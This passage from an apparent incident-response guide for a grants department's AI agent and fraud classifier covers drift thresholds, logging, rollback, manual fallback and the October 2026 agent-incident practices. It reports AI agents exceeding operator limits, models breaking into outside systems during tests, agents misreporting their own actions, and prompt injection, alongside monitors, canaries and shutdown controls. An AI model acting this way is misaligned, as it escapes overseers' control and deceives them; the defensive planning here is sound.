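AISI's outdated judgement about internet access shows how an organisation can miss the first of these even when its job is to test new models. The department should name one person to receive the vendor's notices and read security news. Otherwise, a new version might affect an old risk decision without anyone noticing.

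Detecting a shift in inputs requires a numerical threshold. The grants service receives about 3,300 applications a month. If 5% normally get high fraud scores, the expected number is about 167, with a standard deviation of about 13. A month with fewer than about 130 high scores or more than about 205 is outside three standard deviations of the expected number and needs an explanation. The cause may be innocent, such as a new scheme that attracts younger firms. A fall matters as much as a rise, because applications from a gang that has learned to fool the classifier get low scores.

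### Logs that make an incident reconstructable

To reconstruct what happened to one application, the department needs:

- the complete prompt, including the retrieved documents
- the versions of the model, the standing instructions and the surrounding software
- the model's output and every action it requested, including those the software refused
- the account that carried out each action
- the officer's decision, and a reliable time for each step.

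Logs are needed because running the model again may give a different answer. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists this among the problems that participants raised at NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents. The agent must not be able to edit the logs. TechRadar recommends relying on records made by the systems that an agent acts on, such as the email server, and treating the agent's account of its own actions as an unverified claim.

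The department also has to keep its logs long enough to investigate incidents discovered months later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 141,000 stored transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. An organisation that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the evidence of the fourth incident. Because the grants classifier retrains only once a year, the department should keep records of label changes for at least two years. Full prompts contain applicants' financial details, so there is a case for deleting them sooner and letting fewer people read them.

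### When to roll back or return to manual work

Rolling back means restoring an earlier version of the model or software. It works when a fault appeared after a known change and the earlier version is sound. If this year's classifier learned from corrupted labels, the department can restore last year's while it cleans the archive, unless the corruption began earlier. Rolling back does little to protect against hidden instructions, because older language models are vulnerable too. The department can roll back a hosted model only if the vendor still offers the old version.

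The department should return to manual processing if it cannot find the cause, if the logs or monitors have failed, or if it has no version it trusts. It can stop one part of the system at a time. Japan AISI, the British institute's Japanese counterpart, warns that organisations that cannot see or contain a fault may shut down far more than necessary. Saul (2026), who heads an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to work out in advance what they can isolate without breaking the service, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. The grants department could disable the email tool first, then the whole agent, and leave the classifier running. It should disable the agent by withdrawing its credentials, since isolating one machine may not stop an agent that uses several connected services.

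Participants at the NIST workshop warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk. The department's software could therefore suspend the agent automatically after, say, three forbidden requests in an hour.

Manual work also needs enough staff. If an officer takes 45 minutes to assess an application without the agent, 160 applications a day would take 120 hours, which requires 16 officers working seven and a half hours each. With only ten officers, the backlog would grow by 60 a day and reach 1,200 in four working weeks. The department should decide beforehand whom to serve first, such as sole traders at risk of closing, and practise working manually for one day each year so that officers remember how to do it.

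### The October 2026 incident-response practices

On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The practices cover five stages. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describe most of the content, and a Russian news report, *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), adds details on the later stages:

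| Stage | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Give agents the least access they need; allow only listed network connections; build ways to stop an agent quickly; hold drills; use outside auditors; start only when senior leaders accept the risk |
| Detect | Define what each agent may do; plant "canaries", decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits; red-team the monitors |
| Respond | Set shutdown rules, including for failed monitors; isolate systems and revoke credentials; preserve evidence; find the root cause |
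| Recover | Test the return to normal work in advance; confirm that monitors, logs and shutdown controls work before restarting; record the remaining risk |
| Report | Tell affected parties; meet legal duties to inform the government, and share further details voluntarily; tell the public where appropriate, as early as feasible |

Two of the practices cover preparation and, according to Inc. Russia, three cover reporting. The agencies advise organisations to assume, when designing controls, that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. Most of the advice is ordinary incident response applied to agents, so a department can add it to its existing plan.

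The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. TechRadar criticises the monitoring advice for covering the model, the software around it, the machine and the network but not the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. For a department with a hosted agent, those accounts are often the part it can monitor best. More suitable guidance may follow, as NIST (2026) recorded repeated calls for guidance on monitoring AI systems after deployment, and the institute plans to update its main incident-response guide for AI.

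The definition of an incident is the biggest obstacle for the grants service. A "control incident" occurs only when an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The definition of a control incident excludes prompt injection, the top threat in the grants register. Staff may also be unable to tell in the first hour whether an agent followed an attacker or went wrong by itself. The department's own plan should therefore begin with what the agent did, such as sending a forbidden email, and leave the cause to the investigation.
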